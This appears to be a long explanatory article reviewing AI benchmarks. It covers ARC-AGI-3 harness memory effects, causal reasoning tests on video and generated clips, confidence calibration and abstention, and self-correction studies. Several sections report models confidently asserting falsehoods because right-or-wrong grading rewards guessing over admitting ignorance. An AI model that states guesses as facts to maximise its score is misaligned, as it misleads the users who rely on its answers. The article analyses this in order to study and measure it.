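OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but the foundation's tests of GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion.

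Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort.

The 62.7% score, from the standard harness, is the one to compare with other companies' models, though it depends partly on whether a model can write itself adequate notes. The 99.9% score is closer to what a user gets from a product that keeps its reasoning between steps. Much of the launch coverage compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

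The harness alone also does not explain the 99.9% score. The features ARC Prize describes preserve what the model has already worked out and contain no hints about the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers warn the record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation, but that is a poor description of a memory setting. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. For games of this type, this is strong evidence against the middle form of the critics' claim, because the model had to find the rules by acting. However, a score cannot rule out the possibility that a developer trained a model on many similar games.

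The loss of reasoning between moves may also explain some of the failures in the error analysis. A model that loses its reasoning after every move can be expected to notice separate effects without combining them, or to reopen questions it had already settled. The loss is a less convincing explanation for mistaking a game for Breakout, or for keeping a false theory from one level to the next. Running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 again with their reasoning preserved would show how many of the failures were due to the models themselves.

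We can't infer much from either score about how a system would handle messier experiments. ARC Prize points out that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, and it does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is generally intelligent. In ACED, the same model fixed only about half of the failing systems. The data there were noisy and sometimes misleading, and the model had 15 experiments to search about 25 controls at many possible doses. Testing systems on versions of ARC-AGI-3 where actions work only some of the time, or where the player has a fixed number of moves to find the rules, would help show which of these differences matters most.

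## Testing cause and effect in video of the physical world

In a video test, a model can only watch, whereas in game experiments it can also act and observe the result. It has to identify real objects and movements in the video before it can reason about them, so a wrong answer may come from perception errors or reasoning errors, and it is often hard to tell which.

Researchers try to separate the two by asking several kinds of question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DMC-CF*, explain their method with a simple scene in which a block slides along a rough wooden board, slows down and stops. Four questions about such a clip might be:

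| Kind | Question | What the viewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Which way did the block slide? | Sight of the event |
| Anticipation | If the clip ends while the block is still sliding, what happens next? | The block's motion, and what friction does |
| Intervention | What would oiling the board do to the next push? | How friction affects sliding |
| Counterfactual | With half the friction, would this push have sent the block off the end? | All of these, and two distances |

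Halving the friction doubles the distance a block slides, so to answer the last question, a viewer has to estimate how far the block slid and how much board was left. A model that applies the rule correctly but misestimates either distance gets the answer wrong.

### Real footage and five types of question

*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) used footage from cameras that people wore while playing basketball, climbing, cooking or repairing bikes. Annotators wrote five types of questions about the footage. Descriptive questions ask what happened, anticipation questions ask what will happen next, and planning questions ask which steps lead to a goal. Counterfactual questions ask what would happen if something in the clip were different, while hypothetical questions ask what else could happen in the same situation.

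Each question has five options. Language models wrote the wrong options and removed words that hinted at the right one. The researchers then dropped about 39% of the questions because a model had answered them from the text alone. They wrote a second version of every question, with the wrong options reworded and all five options reshuffled. A model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly. The finished test has 793 pairs.

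Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of the six models.

| Accuracy (%) | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash, single answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 90.6 | 84.2 | 76.0 |
| Planning | 84.0 | 75.9 | 68.8 |
| Anticipation | 83.5 | 57.2 | 45.2 |
| Counterfactual | 76.6 | 61.8 | 49.5 |
| Hypothetical | 75.9 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| All | 84.8 | 71.6 | 61.7 |

Foss and colleagues compare the first column with the last and report a gap of 23 points. But no person saw both versions of a question, so the human figures are for single answers. The gap on single answers is 13 points. Two of the guards also widen the gap somewhat, because one removed questions that a language model could answer and the other removed questions on which the most common human answer differed from the answer key.

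Even so, the gap is much larger for anticipation (26 points) than for description (6 points). Gemini received only ten frames per clip, with its reasoning switched off, and it is hard to tell where a climber is heading from one frame every few seconds. But missing frames are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people who saw only the last frame still answered 71.6% of the anticipation questions correctly.

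Some questions in the causal categories mainly test perception. One counterfactual item asks whether the player has another ball available if the first gets away. Foss and colleagues note that answering it requires recognising another object in view. A hypothetical item asks whether enough milk remains to make another serving of a drink. A model could reason well about cause and effect and still fail these items because it did not see the ball or the milk.

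The guards against guessing from the text worked fairly well. A large text-only model got both versions right 25% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing the same option twice at random. It scored 35% on counterfactual questions, so some of those can still be answered from the text alone.

Meta FAIR, the laboratory that made the test, keeps the answers private and scores submissions through a public leaderboard, which limits contamination. The scores above date from June 2025 and none of the six models is current, so these results don't establish how well today's systems predict what happens next in a video.

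### Scoring the explanation as well as the answer

*Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also scored models' explanations. Its test, CausalPhys, has 3,062 questions about images and videos in four domains: perception, anticipation, intervention and goal orientation (choosing an action that achieves a result). Annotators with scientific or technical training drew a causal graph for each question. Models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and a language model checked which parts of the graph that reasoning covered.

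The best of eleven models, InternVL3, answered 59.2% of questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 58.9%. All eleven date from 2025 or earlier, and the main results include no human score. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 57% and 60% in every domain. These similar scores don't mean that it perceived and reasoned equally well, because the perception domain includes mechanics and optics questions that require inference.

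InternVL3's explanations included 70% of the items in the graphs but only 31% of the causal links. Tang and colleagues conclude that models recognise things without grasping how they affect one another. This overstates the contrast, because an explanation can include a link only if it mentions both of the linked items. If mentions were independent, both items would appear about 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). By that rough estimate, the explanations included around 60% of the links whose items they mentioned. A short explanation may also omit a link that the model used.

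A training experiment confirms that a model's answers can improve while its explanations get worse. When Tang and colleagues trained a small model on correct answers alone, its accuracy on held-out questions rose from 53% to 68%, but the share of causal links in its explanations fell from 21% to 9%. They think the model learned to guess. It may also have learned to write less, because its training did not reward explanations. Training on explanations that followed the causal graphs raised accuracy to 71% and the share of links to 26%. That model also improved by four points on a separate physics test without further training, so it had learned something that applies beyond CausalPhys.

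### Changing two things at once

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models only on counterfactual questions. They collected 1,614 real clips, averaging about nine seconds, and had annotators write 5,317 questions about them. They converted these to yes/no form and had a language model build harder ones by adding a second condition.

In the block example, the simple question might be whether the block would have kept sliding if the board had been perfectly smooth, and the answer is yes. A harder version adds a brick in the block's path, which changes the answer to no. Another version adds a condition that was already true in the clip, such as the block moving to the right, and the answer remains yes.

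Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 87.3% on the simple questions and 63.3% on the harder ones. On harder questions whose answer is no, it scored 53.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. To tell whether it was guessing, we also need to know how often it made the opposite error of saying no when the answer is yes, just as missed and false links in a text have to be considered together.

| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Says no when a second change makes it right (%) | Says no when the answer is still yes (%) |
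|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7 | 53 | 26 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 73.7 | 39 | 29 |
| Claude 4 | 72.3 | 46 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.9 | 49 | 39 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 61.5 | 68 | 71 |

Qwen3-VL Instruct has the highest score in the middle column only because it answers "no" to most of these questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it rejects any supposition that conflicts with the footage. Gemini does respond to the second change but misses nearly half of the cases where the change matters.

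Some of those misses may be errors in the answer key. The key is right only if the added condition prevents the outcome, and a language model wrote that condition. Human reviewers checked whether 50 of these questions depended on the video and whether they contained invented content, but not whether the answers were right. A human score would have exposed a faulty key, but the results table does not include one.

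The comparison between companies is also uneven. Gemini and the Qwen models received the video itself, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4 received one frame every two seconds, or about five frames for a typical clip, and a collision can easily happen between frames.

### Seeing or reasoning?

To find out where a model goes wrong, a tester can replace the video with a correct written description and ask the same questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model correctly answers 55 of 100 counterfactual questions from the video, 80 from the description and 30 from the question alone, while people correctly answer 90 from the video. The model trails people by 35 points, and the description recovers 25 of them, so most of the gap comes from how the model perceives the video. If it had scored only 57 from the description, most of the gap would come from its reasoning. The score from the question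 alone measures how many questions the model can get right through guesswork and general knowledge.

The description has to be written carefully, because it can do some of the model's reasoning for it. "The block slowed because the board was rough" gives away the cause. Even "the board was rough" hints that roughness matters, which the model would otherwise have to work out. This control therefore tends to overstate how much of the failure comes from perception. *CaST-Bench* (2026) reports that models answer causal questions better when given accurate causal chains tied to places and moments in the video. But these chains give away the cause and much of the reasoning along with the facts, so we can't tell whether the facts or the reasoning produced the improvement.

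In a second control, which doesn't use descriptions, the tester asks about each fact the causal question depends on, such as how much board was left, and counts a wrong causal answer as a reasoning error only if the model got all those facts right.

In *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a control similar to the first one into CounterVQA, a test with over 3,000 questions on about 700 videos. Some questions concern two neighbouring events, such as whether a person would still have added hot water to a mug without first pouring milk. Others concern a longer chain of events, such as opening a drawer, taking out a bowl and putting a cucumber in it. A third group concerns events that never happened in the video.

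Chen and colleagues had two text-only models try each question using written captions and kept only the questions that these models answered correctly, which removed about 80% of them. They then found that video models did reasonably well on simple questions but much worse on long chains. They conclude that the models can reason about causes in text but struggle to apply this to video.

The filter only partly supports that conclusion, because the models that passed the questions were not the ones that later failed them. Giving each video model the captions as well would fix this problem. The answer key also needs checking. One sample question is whether a person would finish cooking an egg if the oven had not been opened. The answer in the key is yes, but according to the accompanying text, no cooking took place.

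Other tests show that perception can fail even when no causal question is asked. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) tests the use of direct visual information in video. On a task with two options, people scored 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58%, not far above guessing. Models can also have trouble picturing how a scene would look after a change, a step between sight and causal knowledge. In *MindEdit-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 34.6% of such questions about photographs correctly, compared with 87.9% for the majority vote of a group of people. A majority vote usually beats a typical individual, but hardly by enough to explain that gap.

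The opposite mistake is to credit a model with understanding a video that it misread. On a research blog, Cui describes a model that correctly predicted how an object would have moved if its velocity had been reversed, yet reported a wall collision that never happened. Cui calls this a "blind simulator". *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* guards against this mistake by using pairs of nearly identical videos for which the same question has opposite answers, an approach similar to the paired treatment tables described earlier.

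### Generated videos that look right

Some researchers hope that video generators, which produce footage from a picture and a text prompt, will learn to simulate the world. A generated clip can look realistic even if its events don't follow from the starting scene. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the events do follow, using 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off another, as in a run of dominoes. Physics software calculated what should happen in each scene. The researchers gave nine openly available generators the first frame and a prompt, then compared the resulting videos with the simulation.

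They measured agreement by the overlap between the areas that moved:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area that moves in both videos}}{\text{area that moves in either video}}$$

The average overlap was 0.194 when timing was ignored and 0.043 when the motion also had to occur at the right moment. The best generator, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, scored 0.312 and 0.080, respectively. Stretching and shifting the videos in time helped only a little, so timing was not the main problem.

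Spelling out the whole chain of events in the prompt helped generators more with the events than with the motion. The average score on questions about which events occurred rose from 0.193 to 0.325, but the strict overlap reached only 0.067.

These overlap scores penalize small timing errors heavily. If a predicted block follows the right path but lags by half its width, its overlap with the correct position is only one third, and if it lags by a full width, the overlap is zero. A single image also doesn't always determine what happens next, because small differences in friction or weight can change the course of a chain of collisions. The researchers could show what score is attainable by rerunning the simulation with slightly different settings and measuring how well the two runs overlap.

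The intervention test requires more than a realistic video. The researchers removed, moved or resized an object, or changed its mass, and generated a second video. Only the motion that depends on that object should change. In some pairs, the two videos were nearly identical even though the change should have mattered. In others, motion changed where it should have stayed the same. The best scores for preserving unaffected motion were only about 0.25 to 0.30, although a generator that gets the original motion wrong is unlikely to score well on this measure.

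Li and colleagues also examined 90 videos to find where each first went wrong. In 84% of them, the first failure was an inconsistent scene or an expected event that never happened. In the other 16%, it was in how one event led to another, the order of events, or the outcome. Most of the videos therefore failed too early to test a long causal chain.

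## Testing whether confidence tells right answers from wrong ones

The critics also complain that AI systems fail to notice their own mistakes. The simplest test is to ask a model questions with known answers and record how confident it is in each answer it gives. The model doesn't have to review its reasoning or correct anything. But if it is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, its confidence gives it no basis for deciding which to check.

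### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 95% to its right answers and 85% to its wrong ones.

Model A is perfectly calibrated because its stated confidence equals its success rate, but that confidence can't be used to find errors because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Model B gets 70 of 100 answers right, with 95% confidence in the right answers and 85% in the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 85 = 92%, which is 22 points too high. But rechecking every answer below 90% confidence would find all 30 errors without rechecking any right answers.

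AUROC measures this second quality, discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A scores 0.5 and Model B scores 1.

To compute calibration error, testers group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. A common version squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root:

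$$\text{calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,(\text{confidence}_k - \text{accuracy}_k)^2}$$

Here n_k is the number of answers in group k, and N is the total number of answers. Model A's error is zero. Model B has a gap of 5 points on its 70 right answers and 85 points on its 30 wrong ones, which gives an error of about 47 points. A model can therefore be very poorly calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

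Model B's fault is also easier to fix. Someone with a record of its past results can read 95% as "right" and 85% as "wrong", but no relabelling would help with Model A. Discrimination is the more relevant measure for testing the claim that models cannot notice their mistakes. Calibration matters more to a user who sees one answer and has no record to compare it with, because that user would take 85% to mean the answer is probably right.

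### Four ways to measure confidence

Any model can be asked to state its confidence as a number, but the model generates that number like any other text, and the response format affects it. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a finding by Dai that discrimination changes substantially when the scale runs from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, because models favour round numbers. If a model answers "95" to almost everything, another scale may reveal differences in its confidence.

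Testers can also read the probability that a model assigns to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability of "B" directly as the model's confidence in that answer. When the model writes its own answer, it may split its probability between "14 March" and "March 14th", so a low probability for either does not necessarily mean that it is unsure of the date. Outsiders often cannot see these probabilities for commercial models.

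A third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Disagreement can expose a guess, but repetition cannot expose a mistake that the model makes consistently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. When they asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten attempts, although the correct answer is one.

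Finally, testers can let the model withdraw an answer or pass the question to someone else. This comes closest to what a user needs, but the decision depends on the threshold for keeping an answer as well as on the model's confidence. Model B would sensibly keep an answer it rated 85% likely to be right, so it would keep all 100. An observer who saw only those decisions would conclude that it could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Asking an agent to predict whether it will finish a task is more complicated still, because success also depends on what happens along the way.

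### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

In 1990, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens proposed that monitoring and control can each occur without the other. For example, a student who senses that an answer is wrong but hands it in anyway is monitoring without control. Control without monitoring would be a student crossing out every answer.

Cacioli built a battery of 524 questions around this distinction and gave it to 20 models. The tasks cover learning invented categories, judging factual claims, social reasoning, attention, comparing magnitudes and deciding whether to ask for help. In the first five, the model answers, then chooses whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. The main measure is the withdrawal gap:

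$$\text{gap} = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right})$$

For a yes-or-no signal like this one, AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the gap.

| Model | Average gap (points) | Equivalent AUROC | Rank in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.4 | 0.70 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6 | 0.66 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.9 | 0.64 | 7 |
| GLM-5 | 14.6 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 1.5 | 0.51 | 4 |
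| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 | 0.50 | 6 |

A 40-point gap between the share of wrong answers a model withdraws and the share of right ones is useful, but it leaves many errors in place. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, then withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, it keeps 63 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Its accuracy on the answers it keeps is 81%, up from 70% on the full set.

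Eight of the 20 models had average gaps of at least 15 points. Five others, four of them Gemini models, kept at least 95% of their answers whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, even though it got every question right in four of the tasks. Cacioli says the behaviour of the five confident models is consistent with monitoring without control. It is equally consistent with no monitoring at all, and the choice to keep or withdraw an answer can't distinguish the two. Also asking those models for a numerical confidence rating would help to do so.

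Many of the gaps are also based on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6's largest gap, 93 points, comes from the magnitude task, where it made two mistakes on 88 questions (97.7% accuracy). If the model's average gap weights the five tasks equally, leaving that task out lowers the average from 39.4 to 26.0 points. Gemini 3 Flash made only about 14 mistakes on the 362 questions in the four tasks scored for accuracy, so keeping all its answers did little harm.

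Cacioli describes the rankings for accuracy and withdrawal as largely inverted, which would mean that more accurate models are worse at flagging their errors. But the correlation he reports between the two measures is 0.16, which suggests that accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a model flags its errors.

The task about asking for help has a similar problem. Before each question, a model chooses to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that it monitors its answers but does not regulate what it attempts. Under this scoring, though, a hint raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right without it is below one half. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 0.910 implies about six wrong answers in 71 direct attempts, so answering almost everything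 directly was close to the best policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 took hints on 13.9% of questions and scored 0.803.

The battery's clearest evidence for the critics comes from six misleading questions in the learning task. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only one of the task's 98 questions, so it answered at least five of these six correctly. Six questions are too few to show how common such confident failures are.

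### Judging and acting

In *MEDLEY-BENCH*, Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026) claim that larger models get better at judging reasoning but not at acting on that judgement. They gave 35 models 130 problems in medical diagnosis, troubleshooting, code review, software architecture and statistics. Each model first analysed a problem alone and stated its confidence in five claims. It then reviewed its analysis with a checklist, and revised it after reading eight other models' analyses and a summary of the majority view. Other language models judged the written responses, and the researchers combined those judgements into scores for abilities including evaluation and control.

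The published scores do not support the claim.

| Model | Evaluation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 69.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 72.9 | 80.1 |

From GPT-4.1 Nano to GPT-5.4, control rises by 20 points and evaluation by 21. Control is higher than evaluation in 34 of the 35 models. Abtahi and colleagues report that evaluation is every model's weakest ability relative to its own average, and they call this a gap between knowing and doing. If anything, the result suggests the opposite, that models are worse at judging than at acting.

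Neither reading is secure, because the scores for the two abilities are not on a common scale. A single factor accounts for 80% of the variation between models, and it may largely reflect how well they express themselves. Cacioli also found no common trend with model size. On his factual-claims task, the withdrawal gap shrank with size among Qwen models, grew among GPT-5.4 models and stayed flat among Gemma models.

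The models' revisions are more informative than the judges' opinions of their prose. Five models revised 37% of their claims on average when given only a general request to review their analysis. A checklist asking for their least certain claim, the best counter-argument and any contradictions raised this to 96%. Abtahi and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that self-revision needs to be activated. But revising nearly every claim when prompted, like withdrawing nearly every claim, gives a user little information about which ones were wrong.

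In a further experiment, the researchers reversed the confidence figures in the majority summary and left the other models' arguments unchanged. The scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed by only 0.2 points, while Mistral Small 3.1's changed by 11.6. They infer that some models respond to arguments and others to the count of opinions. A model that changes its answer after seeing other opinions may have detected an error or simply followed the majority. The main test often can't distinguish the two, because 100 of its 130 problems were designed to have no single right answer.

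### What models do when they don't know

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions. For its public leaderboard, Scale AI asks each model for its confidence and computes the squared version of calibration error. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the leaderboard's figures from 18 February 2026. The last column below gives the approximate calibration error of a model with the same accuracy that always reported 100% confidence.

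| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always certain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 94 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy but was barely better calibrated than a model that never reported any doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro reported some justified doubt. All five models were seriously overconfident on these questions, which supports the weak form of the critics' claim. But the figures don't measure discrimination, because Model B, whose confidence separates every error from the correct answers, would look as bad as Claude Opus 4.6.

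Mistakes in the answer key may inflate the measured errors, because a model that is right and confident counts as overconfident when the key is wrong. A July 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly replicated this finding.

AA-Omniscience measures whether models decline to answer when they should. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. It publishes the net score on a scale where 100 means every answer was right. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions the model got wrong or declined.

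In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 with 57% of answers right and a net score (percent right minus percent wrong) of 20. GPT-5.5 must therefore have answered about 37% wrong and declined about 6%, so it gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it did not get right. In early September, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 with 67% right and a net score of 43. This implies that it answered 24% wrong and declined 9%, giving a wrong answer to about 73% of the questions it did not get right. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 with lower accuracy than Claude Fable 5.1, so it must have given fewer wrong answers.

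These newer models do better, mostly because they answer more questions correctly. If Claude Fable 5.1 had declined to answer as rarely as GPT-5.5, its net score would still have been about 39. Declining to answer more often accounts for only about 4 of the 23 points by which it leads GPT-5.5.

A high rate of wrong answers does not prove poor monitoring either. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, and its confidence in each answer is also 60%. Under this scoring it should answer them all, because it can expect 30 right and 20 wrong, a gain of ten. Its hallucination rate would be 100% even though its confidence was perfectly calibrated. The lowest rate in September was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined nearly every question it did not get right.

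### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain false answers in two stages. In the first, a model learns to reproduce the patterns of its training text. Many facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model that has to produce a birthday missing from its training text can only guess. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. This prediction builds on a statistical method, going back to Alan Turing, that uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen.

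This part of the theory makes errors likely after the first stage but doesn't require the finished model to assert them. It could say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it learns not to, because the usual tests mark answers right or wrong and give nothing for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected scores are

$$\text{guess: } p \times 1 + (1-p)\times 0 = p, \qquad \text{decline: } 0$$

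When a benchmark grades answers only as right or wrong and gives no credit for admitting ignorance, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess could be correct. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays at random would average about three points and 997 false answers, which beats the zero points for a model that admits it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined used this kind of grading.

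They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a mistake costs three points (the paper misprints this as two). A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, the expectation falls to −1, and it should decline. Testers can give the same questions with different targets and check whether the model declines more often as the target rises, without asking it for a number at all.

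The arithmetic proves what right-or-wrong grading rewards, but not how much of any model's behaviour comes from benchmarks, since companies choose their own training rewards and could penalise wrong answers whatever the public tests do. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes this choice for its own models. The closest thing to direct evidence is an older OpenAI chart that the paper reprints. It shows that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning (further training by reward) and less so afterwards.

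Rewards based on human preferences may have the same effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), annotators often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can receive a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues cite several methods of further training that reduced false statements, including common misconceptions.

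AA-Omniscience discourages guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues would go further and put explicit confidence targets into mainstream tests, because a separate test of honesty does little if every other leaderboard rewards guessing. Wu and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, had already tried stating the penalties in the prompt. Giving a model access to search does not remove the incentive to guess, because such leaderboards still reward guessing when the search finds nothing.

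*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues as showing that no language model can avoid false output on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues offer as a counterexample a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". The program would be of little use, but it shows that a model can avoid all false output if declining counts as an acceptable answer.

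### Evidence that models carry usable signals

If incentives cause much of the guessing, a model may state a falsehood confidently even though it holds information suggesting the statement is doubtful. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. Kalai and colleagues add that models' internal activity contains signals that predict whether their statements are accurate. Cacioli's results also agree, since eight newer models withdrew wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones. Together these findings count against the middle form of the claim, that models have no means of recognising their errors.

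Confidence signals do not reveal every error. Liu and colleagues describe work by Simhi and colleagues in which models asserted falsehoods with high certainty across a range of tasks, and no confidence threshold would catch such errors. They also report that researchers disagree about how effective models' confidence judgements are. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in method. Ackerman let models delegate questions or try again, and found limited abilities that varied with the context.

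Discrimination can also come from judging how hard a question looks, which doesn't require self-knowledge. If a test mixes simple sums with unsolved problems, any reader could predict from the questions which answers will be wrong, and a model that did the same would earn a high AUROC without monitoring itself. Psychologists partly correct for difficulty with a measure that Liu and colleagues call the M-ratio, which divides the discrimination of a person's confidence by their ability at the task. This adjusts for overall performance, but a model can still raise its score by noticing that some questions look harder than others.

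A better control would have a second model read only the questions and predict which ones the first model will get wrong. If the first model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.80 and the second model's predictions have 0.78, the confidence adds hardly any information beyond what the second model can predict from the questions. If the second model's predictions reach only 0.60, most of the signal must come from the first model's own knowledge or from its attempt to answer.

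## Testing whether a model finds mistakes in its own reasoning

A low confidence score indicates that an answer may be wrong, but not where the reasoning failed or how to fix it. To test whether a model can find and fix its own mistakes, researchers have it answer a question, review its answer and then revise it, with no tools or outside information.

### How early studies gave the answers away

Early studies reported large gains from this procedure. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of these studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. The model revised only its wrong answers, so it never had to detect an error and could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

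Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions right, and each question has four options. For each answer that is wrong according to the answer key, a program picks one of the other three options at random. This fixes about 10 of the 30 errors. A second round, with two options left for each question, fixes about 10 of the remaining 20. Accuracy rises from 70% to about 90%, although the program cannot detect errors without the key.

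With the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of everyday knowledge rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without it, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one review. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test look plausible and that asking the model to review its answer makes it more likely to choose a different one. GPT-4 was steadier, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0% over two rounds of review. It initially got nine of the 200 questions in that sample wrong, and it changed at least 13 right answers to wrong ones during review.

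A strong model has more to lose from revision than a weak one. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, s the share of those that revision spoils, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

$$\text{new accuracy} = a(1-s) + (1-a)f$$

and revision helps only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a). At 50% accuracy, the model only has to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. At 95%, the rate has to be 19 times higher. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, give an example in which revision spoils 6.7% of right answers and fixes 43.9% of wrong ones. It would raise a model from 50% to 68.6% but lower another from 99% to 92.8%. The 6.7% comes from only three spoiled answers out of 45, so the second prediction is shaky, but the arithmetic applies whatever the rates are.

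Huang and colleagues found two other unfair comparisons. In one method, copies of a model debated their answers. This scored 83.0% on school mathematics with nine responses per question, but a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. In another study, the review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When the first prompt included them, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

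### Finding an error and repairing it

Tyen and colleagues tested detection and repair separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. A model then had to name that step or say that there was no mistake. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly 52.9% of the time. Annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about the mistakes, so the mistakes were not obscure.

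The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the location of each mistake and had it rewrite the solution from that step. Depending on the type of puzzle, it fixed 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when it started from a random step. Tyen and colleagues conclude that models struggle to find mistakes but can correct them reliably. The claim about correction is too strong, because more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every type of puzzle. However, the method was deliberately crude, and the researchers never told PaLM 2 what the mistake was.

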